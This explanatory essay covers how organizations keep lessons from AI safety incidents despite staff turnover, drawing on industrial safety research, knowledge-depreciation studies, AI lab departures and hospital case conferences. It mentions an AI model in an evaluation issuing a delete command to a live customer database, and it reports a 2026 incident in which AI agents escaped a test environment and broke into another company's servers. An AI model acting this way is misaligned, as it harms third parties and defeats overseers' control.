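# Preserving lessons from AI safety incidents across staff turnover and organizations

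## What counts as a lesson, and where an organization keeps it

When an AI system fails or nearly fails, a few people usually learn why. Preserving that knowledge means keeping it usable after those people leave and getting it to other teams and companies that could make the same mistake. The problem is new to AI companies, but factories, chemical plants, hospitals and airlines have struggled with it for decades, and most of the concepts for understanding it come from research on those organizations.

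Suppose an engineer at an AI company runs an *evaluation*, a test of what an AI model can or tends to do, in which the model has to clean up a copy of a customer database. She then reads the *transcript*, the stored record of the model's actions and any visible reasoning, and sees that the model sent a delete command to the real database. The command failed because the password had expired that morning. The setup script had copied the password from her laptop. She deletes the password from the laptop and tells two colleagues what happened over lunch. When she leaves for another job a year later, the script still copies any passwords it finds.

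An *incident* is an event in which an AI system, or the handling of one, caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. Customers lost nothing here, so the engineer saw a *near miss*: an event that could have become an incident, but someone stopped it or luck prevented harm. If the company had a rule that test runs must never touch live data, the same failed command would be an incident even without harm. Safety researchers often draw the line elsewhere. Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) count near misses as incidents in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, because both have much the same causes and only the defences in place determine the outcome. Those shared causes are a good reason to take the expired password seriously under either definition.

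A *lesson* is a finding about why something failed, together with the change meant to prevent a repeat. The engineer found out why the failure happened, but her change fixed only her laptop. A *corrective action* is a specific change that a review decides on and assigns to an owner. In this case, a review might have assigned a named colleague to rewrite the script by Friday so that test runs use a password that opens only the copy. Nobody held a review, so the job had no owner.

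### From the event to a lasting change

For the flaw in the script to stop mattering, somebody has to notice the event, report it, investigate it, write down the finding and change something. Then, perhaps years later, a person who wasn't there has to find the record, or the change has to protect them without it. The lesson can be lost at any of these steps. Drupsteen and her co-authors divide the process into eleven smaller steps. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), ESReDA's guidelines for industries with major accident hazards, also treats learning as a series of steps, from reporting through analysis to corrective action.

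Problems are harder to notice when nothing has visibly broken. In *Increasing the Learning Potential from Events*, Drupsteen, Bos and colleagues (2013) studied four incidents in two Dutch process plants. In one, a pressure relief valve opened and then failed to close, and nobody noticed until the emission had made two contractors unwell. Some staff told the researchers that this happened regularly, while others had never heard of it.

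People who do notice an event may not report it, because they are afraid or because the form is a nuisance. *Selective reporting* is the gap between the events that occur and those that people report or choose for review. Formal procedures don't close this gap. In a survey by Drupsteen and colleagues, 98% of Dutch safety professionals said their organization had formal arrangements for reporting, yet 19% named reporting as the main bottleneck, just below the 20% who chose the most common answer, evaluating the results. Some companies try to avoid leaving the decision until after an event. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company runs its software, advises teams to decide beforehand which events require a written review, such as any loss of data or any release that an engineer has to roll back.

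An investigation can stop at the nearest cause ("I had a live password on my laptop") or reach the wrong one. *Organizational Learning*, a review of the field by Levitt and March (1988), gives reasons to expect this: serious events are rare, their causes are tangled, worries about liability complicate the inferences people draw, and people assume that big effects must have big causes. Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misread what caused what. Preserving such a lesson, even perfectly, may not make a company safer.

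Writing things down takes time, so people never record much of their experience. What they do record may be useless to someone who wasn't there. The plant reports that Drupsteen and colleagues read were too brief, full of abbreviations and short on context, and their titles didn't make clear enough whether they were relevant. Someone hired later can't fill in the gaps from memory, as a colleague who was on shift that day could.

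Once a fix has been identified, someone has to carry it out. In another of the plant cases, a crew repaired the wrong pipe where the lines of two plants cross. Staff had worked out a solution after an earlier, similar mistake, but nobody had put it in place. J. Paul Reed describes a similar problem in software in an essay for ACM Queue. A group meets for an hour, brainstorms fixes, photographs the whiteboard and perhaps enters the fixes in the ticket system. Then a promised feature or the next outage takes everyone's attention.

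Even a completed fix may protect only the people who made it. One of the plants shared information by email, although some of its operators had no access to a computer. Nobody at either plant checked whether the agreed actions had happened.

Drupsteen and colleagues tried to estimate how much potential learning organizations lose. Of their 303 respondents, 65% thought their organization investigated well, 60% that it planned its response well, 51% that it carried out the plan well, and 38% that it evaluated the result well. Multiplying the four percentages gives about 7.6%, so they concluded that organizations use less than a tenth of what they could learn.

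That figure is less reliable than it looks. The multiplication assumes that companies that investigate well are no more likely than others to evaluate well, but the survey answers were strongly correlated. The share of organizations that do all four well is therefore probably higher, though it can't be above 38%. The respondents were also judging work that safety professionals often take part in themselves. The pattern of decline from stage to stage is more reliable, and it implies that a company would gain only a limited amount by putting all its effort into investigations. By the study's own arithmetic, flawless investigation would raise the total only to about 12%.

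### People, documents, routines and tools

*Organizational memory* is the past experience an organization can still use. The standard account is a 1991 article by management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson, which Fiedler and Welpe summarize and test in *How do organizations remember?* (2010). Walsh and Ungson named five places inside an organization where memory is stored: individuals, culture, the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, the organization's structure, and the physical workplace. In *Considering an Organization's Memory*, Ackerman and Halverson note that this list omits internal archives such as databases and paper files, and assume the omission was an oversight.

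A coarser list is easier to use for tracking a safety lesson. Culture can be grouped with people, structure with procedures, and software with the physical workplace. Adding the archives gives four stores: people, documents, routines and tools. Counting tools as a separate store has support in later work by Argote and Fahrenkopf (2016), whose *Knowledge transfer in organizations* treats them alongside members, tasks and networks.

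The engineer told two colleagues about her near miss over lunch, so it is recorded only in their memories and hers. When she resigns, the organization loses the most detailed account, and her colleagues remember a vaguer one until they leave too. Levitt and March expect turnover to erase experience unless the people who had it pass it on. *Knowledge depreciation* is the rate at which an organization's usable experience shrinks over time, and researchers have measured it in several industries.

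When an employee resigns, an organization keeps the documents but can lose the knowledge that they exist and where to look for them. Ackerman and Halverson spent 18 months studying a telephone hotline that answered employees' questions about benefits and personnel policy. Within the first few exchanges of one call, an agent they name Joan had used three software systems, the telephone system and a piece of scrap paper. Most of her mental work was knowing which of these to use, and that knowledge was in her head. Levitt and March add that people most easily retrieve what they have used recently, what they use often and what is close to their own part of the organization. A record of a three-year-old near miss in another team's folder would therefore be hard to retrieve.

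Routines last longer. They include rules, checklists, approval steps and habits of work. According to Levitt and March, they can survive considerable turnover because a newcomer can follow one without having lived through whatever prompted it. But a routine passes on "the lessons, but not the history", so someone who inherits a tedious check without knowing what it is for has little reason to keep it. Routines also suffer when many newcomers arrive at once and there are too few experienced staff to teach them, which is normal in a fast-growing company.

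Keeping a document alongside the routine helps supply the missing history. In one software company that Reed observed for three months, developers used old incident reports to explain past engineering decisions to new team members, including decisions whose reasons the developers themselves had forgotten. Fiedler and Welpe's survey of 122 respondents at firms with several units also gives some support for pairing documents with routines. They found that standard procedures were associated with better organizational memory, and that codification, which means writing knowledge down and storing it where others can get it, accounted for the whole link. The data show only an association, but it makes sense that procedures help memory mostly by making people write things down.

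Lessons built into tools depend least on anyone remembering them. A *built-in safeguard* is a lesson turned into equipment, code or an automatic test, so that it works even if nobody knows why it is there. If the setup script won't start when it finds a live password, the engineer's successor is protected from the first day. But the safeguard covers only the failure somebody thought of, in the system it was built for, and it disappears if a later team replaces the script or deletes a check that looks pointless. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that organizations deploying AI have explicit routines for turning near misses and other observations from the field into updated evaluations. The paper bases this recommendation on an analogy with other high-risk industries and reports no trial of it.

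A written *postmortem*, the review that sets out what happened, why, and what will change, belongs among the documents. Its lesson reaches routines and tools only through its corrective actions. But the most common template Reed collected serves to record that the company "did something", with no check on whether the action was finished or worked. Google has senior engineers review each draft, on the principle that an "unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed", and then files it in a repository of past incidents.

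A training session teaches a lesson to current staff, so it has to be repeated as staff change. It becomes a routine when a company runs it for every new intake. Google trains new engineers with the Wheel of Misfortune, in which a group of engineers acts out an incident from an old postmortem. The person who led the original response attends to make it feel real, so the exercise loses some of its realism when that person quits.

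An automatic test is a tool. For the password, it would be a few lines of code that run before every evaluation. Of the three, only the test would still work if everyone involved had left and nobody had opened the file.

### Reviews without blame

None of these stores can preserve what the engineer won't admit, and her account includes the awkward fact that she kept a live password on her laptop. A *blameless review* looks for causes in systems and conditions rather than for a person to punish. Software firms took the idea from older safety fields. Its best-known statement in the industry is a 2012 post by John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy, later republished on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Allspaw drew on the safety writers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel. Dekker mocks the belief that removing the "bad apples" removes human error. Hollnagel holds that people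 have accidents because they think the bad outcome is impossible or unconnected to what they are doing, or because they think the risk is worth taking.

Google traces blameless culture to avionics and to healthcare, where hospitals discuss deaths and complications in regular case conferences. Allspaw may have coined the phrase "blameless postmortem". A commenter who appears to be him claims credit for it under The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*

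At Etsy, engineers who contributed to a failure describe what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. He argues that without that protection, engineers withhold details. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, hidden weaknesses stay hidden, and the same engineer or another repeats the error. For a company with high turnover, the repeated error matters most, because firing the engineer removes the person who best understands the mistake and leaves the script unchanged.

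The usual objection is that this lets people off the hook and blurs who is responsible. Allspaw first answers no, then "Well, maybe", depending on what "off the hook" means. Etsy doesn't punish the engineers involved, but it requires them to explain the failure, help design the fixes and teach everyone else how to avoid it. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this forward-looking accountability. According to the Quartz article *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, Etsy staff have even emailed colleagues unprompted to admit a mistake and warn them against repeating it.

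This answer is convincing for the engineer at the keyboard, but less so for people higher up. Google's version assumes that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. If a manager knew about the script and decided to ship first and fix it later, a review limited to systems and conditions can miss that decision. Giving every corrective action a named owner makes people somewhat responsible for the follow-up, but not for what already happened. The evidence that blamelessness prevents repeat incidents is also thin. Google credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages but gives no figures, and Allspaw's case rests on reasoning and his experience at one company.

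## How much knowledge is lost when staff leave

A company that doesn't punish the engineer for her laptop is more likely to keep her, but she will eventually move to another team or company, and in the meantime she will forget details. Economists and management scholars have tried to measure losses like these since 1990, mostly by tracking how many hours of work an organization needs to produce one more unit of the same product, and their estimates differ widely.

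### The depreciation model

Most of these studies rest on one equation:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

K is the organization's usable experience. New output, q, adds to K, and researchers count q in units of whatever the organization produces, such as ships or ambulance runs. λ (lambda) is the share of old experience that the organization keeps from one period to the next, so 1 − λ is the rate of knowledge depreciation. If λ is 1, no experience is lost, and K is everything the organization has ever made. If λ is 0.75 a month and a shipyard with 100 ships' worth of experience stops building, it has 75 ships' worth left after one month, 56 after two and about 3 after a year.

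Depreciation also limits a yard that builds ships without interruption. At a steady output of q, K levels off at q/(1 − λ). A yard that launches four ships a month with a λ of 0.75 never has more than 16 ships' worth of usable experience, or four months of output, even after a decade. With a λ of 0.95, the limit would be 80 ships.

Nobody can observe K directly, so researchers infer it from productivity. They typically assume that the hours needed per ship fall by a fixed percentage each time K doubles, then find the λ that best fits the yard's records. Slow periods are the most informative, because when output drops, a yard that loses knowledge should need more hours per ship than before. While output is climbing quickly, nearly all of a yard's experience is recent, so its records look much the same whether or not it loses knowledge.

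### Ships, pizzas and rockets

*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, 1990) applied this model to the American shipyards that mass-produced Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. It estimated λ at about 0.75 a month, which gives the figure of 3% left after a year.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to primary records in the US National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, which he thought "may well be zero". In a 2025 book quoted in the essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the physicist César Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6% a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would keep between 48% and 69% of its experience after a year. Published estimates for this one wartime industry therefore range from almost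 no experience remaining after a year to possibly all of it.

Part of the gap comes from other changes in the yards. Thompson's data let him control for the mix of products. If a yard switches to a more complicated ship, its hours per ship go up, and the increase will look like forgetting in a model that leaves out the switch. He also tried other shapes for the learning curve, which matters because learning that levels off can look like forgetting too. The standard curve predicts that hours keep falling as experience grows. If they stop falling because there is little left to improve, a model with that curve can fit the data only by giving old experience less weight.

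Changes in equipment also make forgetting harder to measure. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) cites earlier work by Thompson, which found that Liberty shipyards became more productive mostly because they had more machinery and facilities. A study that credits those gains to experience overestimates how much the yards learned, and that error carries into its estimate of how much they forgot.

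Lafond and his co-authors also give an example that is hard to reconcile with rapid forgetting. Ford's output of one armored car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring. With a λ of 0.75, Ford's usable experience should have shrunk and each car should have taken longer to build, but the hours per car kept falling. A study of Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed, but Lafond and his colleagues report that this pattern doesn't hold across their wartime data. They attribute about half of the average fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time, which is another reason to be careful about treating productivity as a measure of memory.

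The slower rates look more credible for the shipyards because they come from better data, but they don't transfer directly to safety lessons. Shipyard workers get constant practice because they repeat the same job every few days. An AI company hopes the failure in the setup script will never happen again, so nobody practises responding to it. On the other hand, a single written sentence ("test runs need their own password") can capture more of that lesson than it could of the skill of welding a hull.

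Knowledge can also persist in one organization without reaching others. Darr, Argote and Epple, in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The stores were franchises of one corporation but had 10 different owners. The cost of making a pizza fell as a store gained experience, but this knowledge faded quickly. Stores also benefited from the experience of other stores with the same owner, but they gained nothing measurable from stores with different owners, even though those stores made the same pizzas.

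Argote, Beckman and Epple found a similar pattern in shipyards. Yards that opened later started out more productive, which suggests they had learned from earlier yards, but yards did not seem to learn from each other once they were running. Rival AI companies have less in common than two pizza franchisees and more reason to keep secrets from each other. If separate ownership was enough to stop better pizza-making methods from spreading, lessons from a near miss probably won't spread between AI companies unless someone deliberately shares them.

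Failures may be easier to remember than routine work. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found that organizations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. That is encouraging for preserving lessons from incidents, but everyone notices when a rocket is lost, and the loss brings an investigation, paperwork and usually a change in the hardware. The engineer's near miss brought none of these. To the rest of the company it was a test run that ended with an error message, so its lesson may well fade as quickly as the lessons of a success.

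### Leaving and falling out of practice

The λ in the basic model combines the loss from experienced people leaving with the loss from remaining staff forgetting what they learned. These need different remedies. Better pay might keep an engineer from quitting, but she needs a refresher to remember an incident from three years ago.

Early studies tried to separate the two by adding hiring and quitting rates to the model, with mixed results. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) explains why that method is weak. If two otherwise identical firms each lose one worker, a veteran in the first and a beginner in the second, their turnover rates are the same, but the first firm has lost far more experience.

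To get around this, David and Brachet tracked individual paramedics. They used records of about 613,000 ambulance runs to injured people in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005, and measured performance by the time from the alert to arrival at the hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. The nearest available ambulance responds to each call, so the results don't simply reflect firms sending their best crews to particular kinds of patient. About 70% of a firm's experience carried over from one quarter to the next, so only about 25% of the experience it had at the start of a year was still useful at the end.

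David and Brachet then gave leavers a separate retention rate, γ (gamma), alongside the λ for people who stayed. In the version with the most controls, which compares each ambulance district with itself over time, λ was about 0.77 a quarter and γ about 0.37. Suppose a paramedic has 100 units of experience. Three months later, the firm still benefits from 77 units if she stays and 37 if she leaves. It would have lost 23 units anyway, and it loses another 40 because she left. Across their analysis, they estimated that the effect of turnover was about twice that of fading skills.

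The difference grows with time. At the same rates, about 35% of an employee's experience is still useful to the firm a year later if they stay, but only about 2% if they leave.

Ambulance work is probably close to a worst case for knowledge loss, because much of the skill is in the paramedic's own judgment and firms can't easily match the crew to the emergency. A company with good records and automatic tests should keep more of what its departing staff knew. David and Brachet expect both kinds of loss to be worse when experience isn't recorded, because remaining staff have no records to refresh their memories and newcomers have none to learn from. They measured speed and had no data on whether patients survived.

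Evidence from aircraft manufacturing fits the idea that interruptions do less damage when key people stay. A 2011 Minneapolis Fed article covers research by economists including Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who had analysed costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. Costs at two manufacturers rose slightly around strikes and then fell back. The managers had stayed, so the people who knew how the whole production line fitted together were still there when normal production resumed.

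Departures also affect the staff who remain. Moon, Bergemann and colleagues (2023) studied staffing and productivity records from the supply chain of a major consumer electronics manufacturer and found that turnover weakened relationships and knowledge sharing between assembly-line coworkers. They estimated that it added $206–274 million in direct expenses. In an AI company, the equivalent would be an engineer who remembers part of an incident but no longer knows whom to ask about the rest.

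### Five people who understand an incident

Productivity curves are an indirect way to think about a single incident. It is simpler to count the people who understand it.

Suppose five people know why something went wrong, and 30% of staff leave each year. Each of the five has a 34.3% chance (0.7³) of still being there after three years, so on average 1.7 of them will remain. If departures are independent, the chance that all five have left by then is about 12% ((1 − 0.343)⁵).

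If two people knew at the start, such as the colleagues the engineer told over lunch, the chance that neither is left after three years is 43%. With ten people, the chance that all have left falls to 1.5%. Telling a few more people is one of the easiest precautions a company can take, though it only delays the loss.

But people who worked on the same incident are often on the same team, with the same manager, and may leave for the same reason. In the extreme case, the five always stay or leave together, with a 30% chance each year that they leave. The average number remaining after three years is still 1.7, but the chance that nobody remains rises from 12% to 66%. It may be more realistic to assume a 10% chance each year that the whole team leaves at once, with enough separate departures to keep each person's yearly risk at 30%. The chance of losing everyone within three years is then about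 30%. All three companies would have the same average turnover rate, although one is more than five times as likely as another to end up with nobody who understands the incident. Teaching hospitals have a planned version of this problem, because their trainee doctors rotate every year.

Growth makes the remaining people harder to find. If a company grows from 500 staff to 4,000 over the same three years, the share who understand the incident drops from one in 100 to about one in 2,300. A new employee who is about to repeat the mistake is unlikely to work near one of these people.

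### Departures from AI labs

AI companies don't publish turnover figures for their safety teams. The best available retention numbers come from the venture capital firm SignalFire. Its *State of Talent Report* (2025) estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, 80% retention over two years means that about 11% leave each year, and 67% means about 18%.

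Those rates are well below the 30% in the example. At OpenAI's rate, an average of 2.7 of the five people would remain after three years, and if people left independently of each other, the chance of losing all five would be about 2%. But the rates cover whole companies, and they don't count people who move to another team and stop working on the problem.

Safety staff have sometimes left much faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that departures that year had reduced the number of people at the company working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most work) from about 30 to about 16. This is one former employee's count, and it depends on whom he considered a safety researcher. If it is right, the group lost roughly the same share of its staff in about eight months as it would have lost in three years at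 the company-wide rate.

Many of those departures were connected. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. John Schulman, a co-founder of the company, took over the alignment work, then left in August for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined. When Miles Brundage left in October, OpenAI also disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI.

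Some of a team's knowledge remains after the team is dissolved. Members who move to another group can still answer questions, and their papers and code are still available. But the company loses the obvious place to take questions and the person responsible for making sure that unfinished corrective actions get done. Meanwhile, Anthropic gained two people who had each led OpenAI's alignment work. Departures that weaken one company's memory can also spread its experience to another, depending on what the people who leave are allowed to say.

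In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that banned them for life from criticizing the company and barred them from revealing that the ban existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned and which could make up most of their wealth. Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for the equity provision and said the company had never used it. OpenAI removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

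A ban like this is especially bad for safety lessons, because an honest account of an incident nearly always includes some criticism of the company where it happened. "We let test runs use live passwords, and a manager knew" is both a useful warning to another lab and a disparaging remark. The release didn't lift former employees' separate duty to keep confidential information secret.

That duty was at issue in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the dismissals on October 1, said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement accusing them of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive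 company information."

The researchers answered with an open letter to the company's safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

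OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its investigation had found clear policy violations, which it called a breach of trust. It gave no further details. Without knowing what the researchers shared, an outsider can't tell which account is right.

Whether or not the dismissed researchers broke the rules, OpenAI has lost at least one person who dealt directly with the outside investigators of a major incident. A detailed report that METR had published in late August preserves some of the investigation's findings. The researchers also fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. That is plausible even if they did break the rules, since colleagues who don't know exactly which actions broke them may share less. OpenAI's concern is reasonable too. If a company can't trust staff with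 sensitive records, it will probably let fewer people read them, and then fewer people will understand the next incident.

### What leavers can take to a new employer

In the United States, an engineer can usually take her skills and general knowledge to a new job, but not her employer's documents or trade secrets. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most agreements that would stop her from joining a competitor. Britain allows such agreements if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some British staff from joining rivals for up to a year.

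A safety lesson can itself be a trade secret. Under US law, information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, says this can include negative results, such as costly research showing that a process won't work. A finding that a certain training method makes a model deceptive could qualify, because a rival that doesn't know it might spend months finding out.

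The engineer with the password is in an easier position. At her next job, she can insist that test runs never use live passwords, because that is ordinary good practice. But she shouldn't bring the script or the transcript, and she would be unwise to name the customer whose data was at risk, so her new colleagues get the rule without the story that would persuade them to follow it. In cases between those extremes, a careful departing employee often can't be sure what she may say, and her safest choice is to say nothing. Whistleblower laws protect some reports to the authorities, but they don't give her a general right to brief a competitor.

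Her old employer can remove much of the doubt by publishing the lesson. Public information can't be a trade secret, so anyone who leaves later can discuss the published part freely.

### When forgetting is useful

Nobody has measured how quickly AI companies lose knowledge. The shipyard and ambulance rates might be too high for them, because they keep much of their work in code and written messages. The rates might also be too low, because the technology changes so quickly that experience goes out of date even when everybody stays.

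If experience goes out of date, losing some of it may do no harm. Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004), in *Remembrance of Things Past?*, used case studies of international business alliances to examine how and why organizations forget. They distinguish accidental from deliberate forgetting, and the loss of new knowledge from the loss of established knowledge. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, an article for managers, associates accidental forgetting mostly with the loss of valuable knowledge. Deliberate forgetting can help a company by removing knowledge that holds it back.

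The same argument fits David and Brachet's framework. When technology changes, the experience of people who stay loses value too, so the company loses less when an experienced person leaves. An AI company may have a long checklist for catching the unusual behavior of a model it retired two years ago. Following that checklist in new evaluations takes time away from looking for new problems. Some old lessons were wrong from the start, like the superstitious learning that Levitt and March describe, and a company is better off without them.

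This is a good argument for discarding knowledge deliberately, but it does little to justify losing it through turnover, because people don't leave in order of how outdated their knowledge is. The engineer who remembers the retired model's odd behavior may also be the only one who remembers the password, and the lesson about the password will apply for as long as evaluations run on machines that can reach live data.

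Deliberate forgetting is safer if each checklist item lists the model and incident that prompted it, so that someone can tell which items no longer apply and delete them.

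## Hospital morbidity and mortality conferences

New *residents*, doctors training in a specialty, arrive at a teaching hospital each year without having seen the previous year's mistakes. Departments pass on lessons from those mistakes partly through the morbidity and mortality conference, or *case conference*, a regular meeting where doctors review deaths and complications among their own patients. These conferences are much older than software postmortems, and researchers have observed enough of them to know a good deal about how they fail.

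### From Codman to a training requirement

Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital, began tracking individual patients' outcomes in the early 1900s. Under his "End Result" system, a hospital would follow each patient's progress, identify errors and review them so that doctors could avoid repeating them. The medical profession rejected the idea. EMOttawa's *The Ottawa M&M Model* (2018), a guide by Ottawa doctors to running case conferences, describes Codman's system as more a way to punish physicians than to make patients safer.

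Anesthesiologists in Philadelphia had more success. In 1935 they formed a committee that reviewed deaths around the time of surgery, discussed them openly among peers and recommended how to manage similar patients. Ruth, Haugen and Grove (1947) published 11 years of findings. In Baltimore, another committee reviewed 1,024 deaths after surgery between 1953 and 1959. *The Baltimore Anesthesia Study Committee* (Phillips, Frazier and colleagues, 1960) attributed 6.3% of them mainly to anesthesia and listed it as a contributing cause of another 12.9%.

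The Baltimore doctors could calculate such figures because they pooled deaths from hospitals across the city. They put anesthesia-related mortality at four per 10,000 operations. At that rate, a department that performs 6,000 operations a year would see two or three such deaths, too few to reveal much of a pattern. Most later case conferences lost the advantage of pooling because they were held within a single department.

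In 1983 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education began requiring American residency programs to hold regular review meetings. *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference* (Dermody, Thorne and Morrison, 2025) points out that the council doesn't specify their structure, content or format. Departments can therefore meet the requirement with very different meetings.

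### Inside one conference

Mayo Clinic's department of family medicine started a quarterly case conference in 2019. *Using Morbidity and Mortality Conferences to Drive Quality Improvement and Reduce Errors* (Lai, Horn and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The department has almost 300 physicians and 75 residents spread over 62 sites, so most would not hear about a mistake at another site by chance.

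A clinician who wants the department to review a case can email it to a member of an eight-person review board. Each member reads the case alone and considers whether it suggests a system change the department could realistically make. The members then vote on whether to accept the case. If they do, they meet to work out the order of events and look for causes, such as missing equipment, poor training or a badly organized workflow.

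In one case, staff turnover contributed to the error. During a woman's routine colonoscopy, a doctor found a mass in her rectum and took a biopsy. Around the same time, the primary care doctor who had ordered the colonoscopy left the practice. Several people handled the results, and a new electronic record system had started to list the colonoscopy and biopsy reports separately. Someone told the patient that she had polyps and should come back in three years. Eighteen months later she began to bleed, and doctors diagnosed invasive cancer.

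The conference takes an hour. A moderator spends the first five minutes explaining its purpose and the rule against finger-pointing. For the next 25 minutes, a clinician close to the case describes in neutral language what happened. The board, invited specialists and the audience then discuss causes and possible changes for another 25 minutes, and people can also send in comments anonymously. The moderator closes with a summary and next steps.

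In the colonoscopy case, the participants proposed a short meeting of nurses and doctors after every such procedure, a standard template for the report, and a direct message to the patient's current primary care doctor if the result was urgent. The board passes its final recommendations to the department's primary care leaders, who decide which are feasible and are responsible for implementing them. Lai and his colleagues don't report whether the new process is in place. Another conference discussed a dying woman who had received intensive care she had said she didn't want. Afterwards, the leaders had the electronic record changed. It now shows an icon for any patient with written instructions about end-of-life care. It also prompts doctors, including any who join later and never hear about the case, to raise the subject with every patient aged 65 or over.

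At the University of Michigan's ear, nose and throat department, by contrast, the resident or fellow most closely involved in a case presents it. The department meets monthly and covers about three cases each time. EMOttawa also wants a presenter who was there, because charts rarely show what the doctor was thinking or how busy the clinic was. This is a reason to hold the conference soon after the case, before the people who can explain it leave.

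The audience also changes as residents finish training. In the United States, training usually lasts three years in internal medicine and five in general surgery, so almost no current resident will have attended a conference held six years ago. A department therefore has to keep reviewing the errors that new doctors are likely to make. EMOttawa advises presenters to avoid rare and fascinating cases for this reason. An emergency doctor may see a painless tear in the aorta once in ten years, but could fail to give early antibiotics for sepsis on any shift.

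Residents also have to learn how to take part. *An Exploration of Psychiatry Residents' Morbidity and Mortality Education* describes a program that since 2017 has required second-year psychiatry residents to take a course in case review. The course starts with nine weeks of hour-long classes and continues with larger case conferences through the rest of the year. By 2023, 48 residents had completed it.

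### Blame

The sociologist Charles Bosk spent 18 months observing surgeons and their trainees for *Forgive and Remember* (1979). He found that senior surgeons distinguished failures of skill from failures of duty. They expected a trainee to make some technical mistakes and forgave them, as long as the trainee admitted each one promptly and didn't keep repeating it. They were much less forgiving of a trainee who hid a problem or neglected a patient. At the conferences, senior surgeons often took public responsibility for what had gone wrong.

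This differs from a blameless review because the surgeons were constantly judging character. It did give trainees a strong reason to admit their errors, at least errors of skill. But the senior surgeons decided which kind of error a trainee had made, and trainees couldn't classify the senior surgeons' errors in the same way.

Fear of blame affects what people report long before a conference. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals. Over six months, investigators looked for errors by reading charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Staff also filled in a questionnaire about their unit and its nurse manager. The better-led units had more errors, although Edmondson had expected them to have fewer. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its rating for the manager's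 coaching was 0.74.

Her explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. The data are consistent with this, since coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors the investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but a statistically insignificant 0.31 with errors that also turned up in the charts. Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse from one of the punitive units after a mistake: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

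Edmondson studied only eight units and couldn't measure how many errors actually happened, so we can't tell whether the better-led units made more errors, fewer or the same number. Her study is still a good reason not to rank teams by how few incidents they report. Detected error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days, and a hospital that rewarded the unit with the lowest rate might have been rewarding underreporting.

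For *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (2003), Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues had trained observers attend conferences at four American teaching hospitals. In both internal medicine and surgery, discussion leaders seldom said plainly that they were discussing an error or admitted to having made one themselves. A resident could therefore attend many of these conferences without learning how a respected senior doctor admits a mistake.

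Since then, many departments have moved the discussion away from individuals. Russell (2021), who chairs a surgery department, writes in *Improving surgery* that the surgeon's role has changed from captain of the ship to member of the crew, and credits this change with revealing flaws in how hospitals organize care. *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation* (Steel, Janda and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of anonymous case conferences in which participants liked the anonymity, but the anonymity did not affect whether they discussed systems or individuals.

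### Cases that never reach the meeting

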